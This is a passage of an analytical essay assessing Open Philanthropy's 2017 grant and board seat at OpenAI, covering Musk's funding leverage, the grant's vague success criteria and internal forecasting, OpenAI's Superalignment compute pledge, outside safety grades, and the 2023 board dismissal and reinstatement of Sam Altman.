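Musk answered within minutes, telling them to "either go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying, because otherwise he was a fool giving them free money to create a startup. Within an hour he wrote again to say that he was not trying to make them accept his earlier proposal, which was no longer on offer. He called himself a fool again in court in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Musk calls himself 'a fool' on the stand*.

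Altman wrote the next morning, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" On 22 September Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue with the nonprofit and knew they would have to guarantee they wouldn't leave to do something else. Later that day she told him that Altman was also happy to keep the nonprofit and continue supporting it.

Brockman was less committed in private. After a meeting with Musk that November, he wrote in his notes that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". He added that if they switched to a for-profit form three months later, "then it was a lie". The judge quoted these notes in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* as evidence that could suggest an intent to deceive. OpenAI replied in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) that Musk's lawyers had picked misleading extracts, and that Musk himself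 had talked in 2017 about moving from a nonprofit to a for-profit company.

The notes are strong evidence that Brockman doubted what Musk was being told. But given his record, Musk does not seem to have always made his gifts conditional on OpenAI staying a nonprofit. A week before his ultimatum, he was negotiating for control of a for-profit company, and he had withheld money during those negotiations. Birchall wrote at the time that a payment was ready to go out when he learned that funding was on pause until the founders "came to terms on the right path moving forward". Musk seems to have used the threat of withholding money twice in a short period, first while bargaining over a company he would control and then to keep OpenAI a nonprofit.

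Neither side put the September assurances into a signed document. That would have been the easiest time to do so, because Musk's money still mattered a great deal and the others were offering to continue on the terms he had asked for. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that no evidence showed OpenAI's leaders had committed to keeping it a nonprofit, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

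### How long each donor's influence lasted

Both donors had four ways to put pressure on OpenAI. The table shows what each of them had and when it ended.

| Lever | Musk | Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|
| The next payment | Quarterly gifts until 2017, then only rent until September 2020 | Possible renewal in 2020, worth little after July 2019 |
| A vote | Board seat until February 2018 | Board seat from 2017 to 2021 |
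| Access | Regular updates, which continued after he left the board | Planned weekly visits, and a director's access until 2021 |
| Publicity | His public association with OpenAI until 2018, then criticism from outside | Public statements at any time |

Musk's donations gave him the most power while he was still making them. Altman testified that when Musk stopped his quarterly gifts, OpenAI was left with "an extremely short runway of cash", according to The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* (2026). Musk testified that he knew of no critical expense OpenAI had been unable to cover as a result. Both may be right, since Hoffman stepped in to pay for salaries and operations.

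But Musk could carry out this threat only once. He never resumed the quarterly gifts, though he kept paying the rent, which was about $3 million a year, or 6% of OpenAI's spending in 2018. OpenAI failed to replace him with other donors. Brockman and Sutskever had thought a serious effort could raise hundreds of millions of dollars, while Altman was confident only of tens of millions. OpenAI's target for 2018 was $100 million, and it raised just under $50 million. Musk had demanded that OpenAI stay a nonprofit, but withdrawing his money probably made that harder.

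Open Philanthropy had promised three years of payments, so its financial leverage came from the possibility of a renewal in March 2020. By then it had very little leverage, because Microsoft had agreed eight months earlier to invest $1 billion, 100 times Open Philanthropy's yearly payment of $10 million. The OpenAI nonprofit received $2.7 million in gifts in 2020, so Open Philanthropy cannot have renewed its support at the old rate.

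Open Philanthropy kept its vote on OpenAI's board, held by Karnofsky, after its grant money ran out. When OpenAI announced its commercial arm in March 2019, he was one of five people on the nonprofit's eight-member board who did not work for OpenAI. He could not decide anything alone, but he was on the board for the decision to create the commercial arm, which mattered most to both donors. Musk had given up his vote more than a year before the announcement, while the founders were still working out how to raise money.

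Musk kept good access to OpenAI after he left the board. He told Newell that Altman gave him verbal and email updates every few weeks. Altman also sent him the terms of the new company in August 2018 and a draft of its announcement in March 2019. Musk did not reply to either, and testified that he "did not read the fine print" of the terms. He made little use of his access, through which he could have learned about the new structure while OpenAI was still finding investors.

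Musk's name was valuable to OpenAI as well. In 2015 Altman had told him that his public support would help with recruitment even if he had no time to give. Musk tried to use this as leverage in January 2018, when he warned that he would "publicly reduce my association" unless OpenAI improved. He left the board three weeks later, and after that he could only criticise from outside. In September 2020 he wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". The following month Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told colleagues that they needed to think through Musk's view. Microsoft invested another $2 billion five months later.

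Open Philanthropy could also have criticised OpenAI publicly, but doing so would have put their partnership at risk. It had let OpenAI staff review its explanation of the grant before publishing it.

OpenAI says it offered Musk equity in its commercial arm several times and he turned it down. Equity would have given him another way to influence the company, as a shareholder. Without it, his remaining option was to sue, and in August 2024 he filed the case that eventually went to trial. Fortune (2026) reported that in May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found he had missed the three-year deadline for suing.

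## Were the goals too vague to tell success from failure?

Open Philanthropy planned to judge its grant partly by whether OpenAI was a positive force, but it did not define the term or say how it would measure it. Critics argue that goals like this are too vague. They may be making up to three complaints at once:

- Nothing that happened could have shown that the goal had failed.
- The funder did not attach a measure or a date to the goal.
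- The funder did not publish a result afterwards.

A grant can have one of these faults without the others. OpenAI could fail to meet the goal "OpenAI will do more safety research", but the goal has no measure or deadline. "OpenAI will employ 20 alignment researchers by March 2020" has both, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met it unless somebody publishes the number. "OpenAI will make better decisions than it would have made otherwise" is harder to test than either, because nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done without the grant.

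### Who objected, and when

A few weeks after the grant, Benjamin Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that OpenAI was getting an endorsement more than money. (He is not Reid Hoffman, the OpenAI donor.) Vagueness was not his main concern, but it came up in the comments on his post, where readers suggested reasons for the grant that Open Philanthropy had not given, such as a secret project inside OpenAI or a three-year trial of the partnership. Hoffman answered that he was considering only the reasons Open Philanthropy gave. If people respond to every puzzling decision with a story in which it makes sense, he wrote, "it's hard to uphold common standards of behavior". His complaint was about the grant's defenders, but it also applies to the grant's goals, because no outcome can count against a grant if supporters can keep adding reasons for it.

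In a 2018 online discussion of a different Open Philanthropy grant, a philosopher of science asked for measures of success. The grant gave $3.75 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on one anonymous reviewer, whose reasoning it did not have permission to share. The philosopher proposed that the funder invite applications on specific questions, have a panel of experts choose among them, and extend the funding after about five years only if the researchers could show results. A defender of the grant replied that the field was too new to have a suitable group of experts. Such milestones would also suit a research project better than a board seat.

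After the OpenAI grant's three years were over, critics complained that Open Philanthropy had not reported any results from it. That timing is reasonable, because there was no final result to report earlier. Some critics also argued from OpenAI's later behaviour that the grant had been an obvious mistake, but this is hindsight unless they can point to something that was known in March 2017. It is fairer to criticise the lack of measures and dates, since any reader could have noticed it on the day Open Philanthropy published its explanation.

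In July 2026, critics made a similar complaint about the AI companies' own promises. The expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies, dismissed the companies' calls for a coordinated pause in development as rhetoric. No company was willing to pause first, and none had defined what would trigger a pause or who would decide, according to *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026). Without those definitions, it is hard to tell whether a company has broken a promise to pause.

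### The questions Open Philanthropy set itself

Open Philanthropy listed three questions for following up on the OpenAI grant. One was whether the partnership had led to concrete differences in OpenAI's activities "and/or changes in our thinking". The answer could be no only if the grant had changed neither OpenAI's activities nor the funder's thinking. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week, and it is hard to imagine him doing this for three years without changing his mind about anything. The question also did not distinguish good differences from bad ones, so the answer would still have been yes if the partnership had led OpenAI to do less safety research.

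Open Philanthropy also asked whether OpenAI still seemed to be one of the few leading AI research groups. OpenAI could easily have failed this test. If Musk had been right in December 2018 that it had no chance of staying relevant without dramatic change, and nothing had changed, the answer by 2020 would have been no. A yes would have suggested that influence over OpenAI was still worth having. But it would not have shown that the grant had worked, because OpenAI could have stayed ahead without Open Philanthropy having any influence over it.

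The remaining question was how far Open Philanthropy agreed with OpenAI's leaders about the risks of advanced AI, and it is unclear what answer would have counted as failure. In 2017 Open Philanthropy was already "no longer aware of any clear disagreements", so there was little room for improvement. It also expected that some might appear later, and saw the two sides' different starting assumptions as an advantage of the partnership. It could therefore have welcomed agreement as a sign of shared values and disagreement as a sign of productive discussion. Agreement also would not have shown which side had persuaded the other.

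When considering renewal, Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether OpenAI appeared to be a significant positive force for reducing the risks of AI, "and/or" whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was "tangibly helping OpenAI move towards becoming" one. The chance of renewal depends heavily on whether "and" or "or" applies. Suppose the evidence is so unclear that a reviewer has a 50% chance of answering yes to each question, independently of the other. The reviewer will approve the grant 25% of the time if it must pass both tests and 75% of the time if it needs to pass only one.

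Open Philanthropy probably meant that a good answer to one question was enough, because an organisation that is already a positive force can't be on its way to becoming one. On that reading, it could renew support for a good lab that it had no influence over, or for a harmful lab that it believed it was improving. Only a harmful lab that it was not improving would fail. Funding a harmful lab that is getting better can be sensible, but Open Philanthropy set no deadline for OpenAI to become a positive force, so it could have given the same reason for renewal every three years. However, it called these its key questions and did not promise to renew the grant if the answers were good.

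Open Philanthropy could have made all of these tests more precise in 2017. The thresholds in the table are only illustrations, and a funder with access to OpenAI's staff could have chosen better ones.

| Test | What would have counted as failure | A measurable version, for March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Differences made by the partnership | No change at OpenAI and no change in the funder's thinking | At least 15% of OpenAI's research staff work mainly on alignment, and two other directors each name three decisions that the partnership changed |
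| OpenAI's position in the field | OpenAI no longer seems to be a leading lab | At least three of five researchers, chosen in 2017, rank OpenAI among the top three labs |
| Agreement with OpenAI's leaders | Unclear | Both sides answer the same ten questions in writing in 2017 and 2020, and OpenAI has moved towards the funder on at least two |
| Renewal: OpenAI as a positive force | OpenAI does not appear to reduce the risks | A majority of five safety researchers with no ties to either side judge that OpenAI has reduced the risks overall |
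| Renewal: the funder's help | The funder sees no tangible improvement from its involvement | OpenAI has adopted two of four safety policies that the funder listed in 2017, and its directors say it would not have done so otherwise |

Some of these versions still depend on opinion, but the funder would have chosen the judges and the pass mark before it knew the result.

Open Philanthropy did not promise to publish its yearly and final reviews of the grant, although it expected that both it and OpenAI would publish more about their thinking as their views changed. As of July 2025, five years after the grant ended, Open Philanthropy's page about the grant had no yearly or final review, no answers to the follow-up questions, and no indication of whether it considered the grant a success. Open Philanthropy may have reviewed the grant privately or discussed it elsewhere.

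### Why measuring the grant was difficult

Defenders of the grant have pointed out that one director's influence is hard to isolate. A board makes decisions together, a private conversation may leave no record, and nobody knows what the other directors would have decided without him. This limits how sure anyone can be about cause and effect, but Karnofsky could still have collected evidence. Before an important decision, he could have written down what he expected the board to do and what he was going to argue for. If the board repeatedly did what he argued for instead of what he had expected, that would suggest he had some influence.

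Such forecasts would depend on Karnofsky being honest about what he had expected, and nobody could check what would have happened without him. An outside reviewer could have helped by interviewing the other directors separately. Open Philanthropy could also have compared OpenAI with DeepMind, where it had no board seat, though many other things could explain a difference between two labs.

Confidentiality is another obstacle, since directors can't publish everything they learn in the boardroom. This may be why Karnofsky did not describe particular decisions. But confidentiality does not explain the lack of targets in 2017, because setting them then would not have disclosed anything from later board meetings. Open Philanthropy could also have used public information to say whether OpenAI was still a leading lab.

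Private forecasts would help the funder learn from a confidential grant but would not help the public, who would benefit from an outside reviewer. In a discussion of another Open Philanthropy grant, one commenter suggested showing the confidential reasons to a few independent people, who could say only whether they found them good. A reviewer of the OpenAI grant could likewise have seen the confidential reasons and published only a one-word answer to each follow-up question. OpenAI would have had to agree, but its staff had already checked Open Philanthropy's explanation of the grant before publication.

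Karnofsky warns that requiring written justification can put staff off good projects. This is a reasonable objection to demanding a convincing public case for each grant, but a much weaker one to short private forecasts, because staff do not have to convince anyone of them. Most of Open Philanthropy's forecasts take seconds or minutes to write, according to *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022). An outside reviewer could bring the problem back if staff began choosing grants that the reviewer would like, so it would be safer to appoint one only after the money had gone out.

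Hits-based giving also makes it more important to recognise failure. A funder that expects most of its grants to fail can't learn much from a single grant, so it has to assess them all together. If it decides which grants were hits afterwards and without criteria, its success rate will depend on how generously it judges them.

A funder may not know which goals are good. Around the end of 2020, Open Philanthropy wrote in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* that it was unsure which intermediate goals would improve the eventual results of advanced AI. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the danger, or it might favour countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might make politics more cooperative by speeding up economic growth, or it might leave less time to prepare. Open Philanthropy called this "sign uncertainty", because it did not know whether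 the effect of reaching such a goal would be positive or negative.

The funder gave an example of how a risk of harm lowers a grant's expected value. A $1 million grant with a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit is worth 40 units on average, or one unit for every $25,000. If the chance of doing nothing is instead 40%, and there is a 20% chance of causing 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to 0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units. Each unit then costs $50,000, twice as much as before, even though the grant is still twice as likely to do great good as great harm. The funder concluded that hits-based giving could tolerate more grants that achieve nothing than grants that do harm.

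Uncertainty about whether strengthening OpenAI would help or harm the world is a strong reason to doubt that a few numbers could have settled whether the grant was good. Open Philanthropy could have counted every alignment researcher at the lab without learning which it was. Forecasts would not have answered that question, and an outside reviewer would have faced the same uncertainty.

A funder that thinks a grant might do harm has all the more reason to decide in advance what harm would look like. In 2017 Open Philanthropy could have listed some warning signs, such as OpenAI giving up its nonprofit form or releasing a system against the advice of its safety staff. These could have been reasons to reconsider even if Open Philanthropy wasn't certain they were bad. It could also have set numerical targets for some things it had already said it wanted from OpenAI, including alignment research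 and analysis of future policy problems.

More than three years after the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it had no concrete list of intermediate goals for AI governance, because its expectations were still changing. It was also unsure what the OpenAI money had supported, and guessed that between 35% and 90% of it, or $10.5 million to $27 million, had in effect gone to governance work.

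Precise targets may also lead people to meet the number and forget its purpose. If OpenAI had needed 20 alignment researchers to keep its funding, it could have given some existing staff new job titles. Private forecasts mostly avoid this problem because the lab doesn't know what the funder is counting, although the funder's own staff might make easy predictions or score themselves generously. An outside reviewer could consider several measures together and discount any that looked inflated. The lab would also have less reason to cheat if its next payment did not depend on the number.

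### Forecasts recorded with grants

Open Philanthropy already had a way to make private forecasts when it funded OpenAI. It started experimenting with them in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. That October, Muehlhauser (2016) wrote on its behalf in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* that its grant decisions relied "crucially" on uncertain, subjective judgements, including judgements about what would happen if it did not make a grant.

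In the system Prieto described in 2022, staff recommending a grant could fill in an optional table with an event, a date and the probability that the event would happen by then. They later marked each prediction as true or false, usually when considering whether to renew the grant.

Some of the predictions were very specific. One gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by 1 January 2018. Another gave an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew a grant, which tests staff's ability to predict their own opinions. A third gave a 75% chance that an expert the funder trusted would think a grantee's work was "very good" after two years. This last kind of forecast would have suited OpenAI because it can cover work that is hard to count, and someone other than the funder judges the result.

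By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions, and 1,345 of them had come due. Staff had marked 382 as true and 361 as false, looked at 115 but left them unassessed, and not yet scored the other 487. The study of the funder's accuracy therefore covers 743 predictions, 55% of those due.

Prieto checked whether the predictions were well calibrated, meaning that events the staff gave a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. They mostly were. The main exception was predictions made with more than 90% confidence, which came true only slightly more than half the time. There were just eight of these, so this is weak evidence that staff were overconfident. Predictions with an average probability of 6% came true 12% of the time.

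He also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and results, where lower is better. For n predictions it is (1/n) × Σ(p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

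Open Philanthropy's average score was 0.217. Untrained volunteers in their first year of the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, scored about 0.21, though on different questions. Open Philanthropy did only a little better than chance because its forecasts did not separate likely events from unlikely ones very well. This ability, called resolution, can reduce the score by at most 0.25 when about half of all events happen. Open Philanthropy's resolution was 0.037, about 15% of the maximum. Poor calibration added only about 0.004 to its score (0.25 − 0.037 + 0.004 = 0.217).

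These results show that the funder could attach measures and dates to thousands of expectations, and that its staff knew roughly how uncertain they were. They are less reassuring about its ability to tell which grants would do well. The staff's calibration may also look better than it was, because the person who made a prediction usually scored it, and the scored predictions may differ from the unscored ones.

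A grantee can meet a funder's forecasts, for example by hiring everyone the funder expected, and still do no good. Only 13% of the predictions looked four or more years ahead, while Open Philanthropy's case for funding OpenAI was about the next 20 years. But longerforecasts can be hard to check. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked at past attempts to predict events at least ten years away and found that the forecasters had often been too imprecise for anyone to judge their accuracy. Open Philanthropy published his report five months before its OpenAI grant was due to end.

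Larger grants tended to have more predictions, averaging about one per $1 million. At that rate, the OpenAI grant would have had around 30. None of the examples in Prieto's study is about OpenAI, so outsiders do not know whether staff made any forecasts about the grant or how they turned out. If they did, publishing even a few now would be an easy way to answer some of the criticism, and most should no longer be sensitive given the age of the events they describe.

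GiveWell, which researches charities and makes grants, has also checked its forecasts. It had made 660 about grants between 2021 and 2023, and it scored the 198 that already had results. It considered its score reasonable but thought it still had a lot of work to do.

### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing

OpenAI made a specific promise about safety in July 2023, when its *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the problem over the next four years, and it aimed to solve the main technical challenges in that time. It added that a solution would have to convince other researchers in machine learning and safety. At least one supporter of Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant took the announcement as evidence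 that the grant had succeeded.

OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later. Six people familiar with the team's work said it had never received anything close to 20% of OpenAI's computing power (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). They said it had a much smaller share of the regular computing budget, which OpenAI reset every quarter, and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra capacity. The team published some research, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. When Leike resigned, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power.

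The sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. Five said the problems got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and then reinstated him, while the sixth said they had existed from the start. But all six agreed on the main point, Leike supported it under his own name, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. The evidence that the team did not get what it expected is strong.

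It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the promise was inexact. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year for four years, or even 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. On that last reading, OpenAI has until July 2027 to keep its promise. OpenAI had also written that it expected many teams to contribute to the work, so it could argue that computing used by other teams should count.

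The words "secured to date" limited the promise further by fixing the amount at 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, while its total kept growing. If that total tripled every year, the promised amount would be less than 1% of it after three years.

OpenAI could have covered these points by promising that the Superalignment team would receive, in each of the next four years, at least 5% of the chip-hours available to the company in July 2023, and that an auditor would publish the figure every July. Anyone could then have checked by July 2024 whether OpenAI had kept its word.

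Even so, the number was useful. Staff could compare what they received with what OpenAI had announced, and a journalist could ask six people the same question and get a clear answer. Nobody could have checked in this way whether OpenAI had become a positive force, as Open Philanthropy hoped it would. But the number measured only what went into the research, and the team could have received all the computing OpenAI promised and still learned nothing useful.

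### Grades from outside reviewers

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large risks from technology, grades the safety practices of AI companies about twice a year. It says it wants to make these practices easy to compare and to create "reputational pressure". For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the experts relied mostly on public policies, research and news reports, along with a survey that four companies did not answer.

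The table compares grades from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) with those that Krishan reported a year later.

| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |

The weakest category in 2026 was existential safety, which means preventing AI from causing human extinction or a similar disaster. Kulp (2025) reported in *It's 'kind of jarring'* that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had earned some of the worst grades possible in the December 2025 edition.

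An index like this is a good way to catch changes in what companies promise. Sabina Nong, who led the collection of evidence for the 2026 edition, told Krishan that Anthropic had once promised to pause on its own if its models crossed certain thresholds. Under the newest version of its policy, it would consider a pause only if its competitors did the same. She also found a gap in Anthropic's limits on military work. They rule out certain uses of its models but not bad outcomes, so even a serious mistake by a model would not cross them if it happened during a permitted use.

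The index is less reliable as a guide to what companies do in private. A lab may get a poor grade if its careful procedures are unpublished, or a better grade than it deserves if its documents are impressive. The reviewers also have to turn very different kinds of evidence into numbers, so a score like OpenAI's 2.10 out of 4 in 2025 looks more exact than any such judgement can be.

Had the index existed in 2017, Open Philanthropy could have included a grade in its renewal standard, such as a B by March 2020. A panel that Open Philanthropy had not chosen would then have decided whether OpenAI had passed. (The institute did have a prior tie to Open Philanthropy, which gave it grants between 2015 and 2018.) This would have been better than asking whether OpenAI "appears to be" a positive force. But a good grade would not show that a donor's money or a director's advice had caused it, or that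 the world was safer with OpenAI than without it, because even the most careful company in a race may speed it up.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future*, published on 1 December 2026, introduced a newer, narrower index that scores how well AI models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index tests the product directly, so a company can't improve its score by writing a better policy. But it can't measure how much the company spends on alignment or whether its board would delay a release, the kinds of decision Open Philanthropy hoped to influence. Written conditions with deadlines are easier to check, and the *OpenAI Report Card* now grades OpenAI's charity against some that the charity accepted in 2025.

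## What did the board seat at OpenAI achieve?

Karnofsky was a director of OpenAI for about four years, but neither he nor OpenAI seems to have publicly named a decision that he changed. Announcements show who sat on the board and when, but his part in its decisions mostly has to be inferred. The clearest evidence of the seat's value dates from November 2023, two years after he left, when the board dismissed Sam Altman and took him back within days.

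### Karnofsky's years as a director

Karnofsky joined the board in 2017. When Musk left in February 2018, OpenAI listed the remaining directors as Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Karnofsky. Karnofsky was the only one of the four who had not helped found the organisation, and he had a quarter of the votes. By March 2019 the board had eight members, so his share of the votes had fallen to an eighth.

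OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of its principles, in 2018. According to Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, part of a campaign critical of OpenAI, the Charter says that OpenAI will try to build safe AGI itself but will "also consider our mission fulfilled if our work aids others" in doing so. There is no public evidence that Karnofsky proposed this sentence, though he was on a very small board that year, and a funder who cared more about safety than about OpenAI's success would want it. Open Philanthropy already believed that OpenAI's leaders shared most of its views, so those leaders might well have written it without him.

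Karnofsky's influence on the commercial arm is just as unclear. He was a director when OpenAI created it in 2019 and when Microsoft first invested, but his votes are not public. If he still disliked the idea of a for-profit company, as Zilis reported he did in 2017, he either lost the argument or accepted the plan in return for safeguards. The main safeguard was that the nonprofit's board kept control, which allowed it to dismiss Altman in 2023. If Karnofsky secured that, it was probably the most important thing he did with the seat. However, Altman said publicly that the board should be able to fire him, so he may not have needed persuading.

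Karnofsky left in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife had helped launch Anthropic. On 8 September that year, OpenAI (2021) announced that Helen Toner had joined the board. She was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and had previously worked at Open Philanthropy.

The published terms of the grant did not give Open Philanthropy a right to name anyone to the board. Many people have still concluded that Karnofsky chose her as his successor, which the timing and her old job make plausible. One participant in an online discussion had heard that OpenAI meant her to replace him, but this is hearsay. Karnofsky later described the arrangement on the Dwarkesh Podcast as a seat for Open Philanthropy "for a few years". Another commenter wrote in 2023 that Open Philanthropy had told him it no longer controlled the seat.

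Toner is therefore best described as an independent director whom Karnofsky may have recommended. Anyone who credits or blames the 2017 grant for her actions on the board assumes that OpenAI would have picked someone quite different without Karnofsky.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive. They were Toner, Sutskever, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer website Quora. The other two directors were Altman and Brockman. If an ally of Altman had held Toner's seat, the directors would have split three to three and the attempt would presumably have failed. If the seat had been empty, the vote would still have been three to two for dismissal.

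Toner's seat was already in dispute. In October 2023 she had published an academic paper that praised Anthropic's safety practices, and she later said that Altman responded by lying to other directors to push her off the board. Without her, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have been three of the five remaining directors, and by voting together they could have filled the empty seats. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist quoted in Willison (2023), argued that Altman would then have had "a full, perpetual board majority". On this account, the vote that Karnofsky may have passed on to Toner decided who controlled OpenAI.

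Open Philanthropy wanted the seat for the sake of safety, but soon after Altman's dismissal Toner said the reason was a lack of trust, not AI safety (Fortune, 2023). At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, she testified that the process began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns about Altman's honesty (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, The Verge, 2026). Sutskever said he had been considering his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. So one of OpenAI's founders started the move against Altman, and he would have been on the board even without Open Philanthropy's grant.

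The dismissal lasted five days. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and many had a financial interest in the commercial arm. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, testified that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever changed sides and signed the petition to bring Altman back. Microsoft's Satya Nadella met the board, and Zilis recalled him saying that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them".

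Altman's conditions for returning included replacing the board with directors whom Nadella approved, according to California Insider. Toner and McCauley resigned, Sutskever also lost his seat, and only D'Angelo stayed. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors worried her because they lacked "the same kind of safety experience", The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.

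The failure has two possible explanations, which suggest different values for the seat. One is that the directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last. In 2017 OpenAI was a nonprofit that relied on donations, and a vote on its board was a real share of control. By 2023 the board was overseeing a company that could not work without Microsoft's money and computers or without employees who stood to become rich, and a director's vote gave no power over Microsoft or the employees.

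The other explanation is that the directors handled Altman's firing badly. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the firing, found that they had acted "abruptly" and had not let Altman respond to their concerns, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*. Murati had serious complaints of her own about Altman, but she testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". With more preparation, the directors might have kept her and Sutskever on their side, and fewer employees might have rebelled.

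Both explanations are probably partly right. Better preparation would have helped, but Microsoft could still have offered jobs to everyone who wanted to follow Altman. A donor who paid for a board vote in 2017 could not have expected it to withstand such an offer.

### How much the directors knew

A board seat is useful to a donor partly because directors should learn things that outsiders don't. Toner had been a director for more than a year when ChatGPT launched, but in testimony that the jury saw on 6 May 2026, she said the board had learned about the launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). She said she was not surprised, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things", and that this made her believe Altman did not want to help the board oversee the company.

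Zilis, also a director when ChatGPT came out, said the whole board had expressed "extreme concern" about learning of it this way. The directors could complain only after one of the most important releases in OpenAI's history.

McCauley's testimony, shown the next day, covered the board's wider relationship with Altman. She joined in November 2018 and said she was "cautiously optimistic" at first because she thought the structure would resist pressure from investors. But it worked only if OpenAI's leaders kept the board informed, and by 2023 she and others had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She also testified to growing doubts about whether the nonprofit's board was meaningfully overseeing the commercial arm, when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise.

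This makes the distinction between trust and safety less sharp than Toner's 2023 statement suggests, since directors who can't rely on what they're told can't judge whether a model is safe to release. Musk's lawyers gave an example at the trial, alleging that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told colleagues that it didn't need one. Their expert witness, the former law school dean David Schizer, said no nonprofit board should accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming the allegation was true, and Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour.

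Altman denied misleading anyone. Musk's lawyer listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had said under oath that Altman lied to or misled them. Altman answered that he did not know what they had said but disagreed (The Mendocino Voice). He also told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board." The jury did not have to decide who was right because it found that Musk had sued too late (Michigan Public, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Still, four people who had worked closely with Altman gave similar accounts, including Murati and Sutskever, who had both supported his return. This is fairly strong evidence that the board was poorly informed in its last years.

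Toner's experience is weaker evidence about Karnofsky's time on the board. OpenAI was much smaller then, and he had planned to visit roughly once a week, so he may have known far more than Toner did. McCauley, who overlapped with him for more than two years, describes optimism that faded. The seat may have been quite informative at first and become less so as OpenAI grew into a business.

One dispute concerns what Karnofsky himself knew about OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements, which required departing employees to promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI retreated from this practice in May 2024 after the news site Vox investigated. Critics then found that somebody had raised the subject with Karnofsky in an online discussion in 2022. He had answered that he did not know whether OpenAI used such agreements and that he had not signed one.

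Some critics read this as a deliberate non-answer. Others took it literally but said he should have found out by asking people he knew at OpenAI or asking Toner to look into it. He was no longer a director in 2022 and had no formal right to the information, so his ignorance is believable. It would be more embarrassing if OpenAI had already been using the agreements before he left in 2021, because his role on the board included overseeing its governance. Public information doesn't establish when the directors learned of the agreements or whether they had approved them.

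The agreements also make it harder to assess what the seat achieved. Former employees are among the few people who could say whether Karnofsky made a difference. If some of them had promised not to criticise OpenAI, their silence doesn't show that its board was working well.

Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that "self-governance mechanisms like those employed by OpenAI will not suffice", even with every advantage, and argued for regulation, according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*. They had an interest in blaming the structure for a fight they had lost. But they had also used the strongest power it gave them, and Toner had probably inherited the board seat that Open Philanthropy's grant had opened.

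### What the funder said about it

In 2023, before the board crisis, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Karnofsky about giving that might do harm, using the OpenAI grant as an example. Karnofsky did not agree that OpenAI had been a negative force, calling the question "highly debatable". He added that the grant was a separate matter, because much of its purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions. He thought this had been important and had brought benefits, but did not say what they were.

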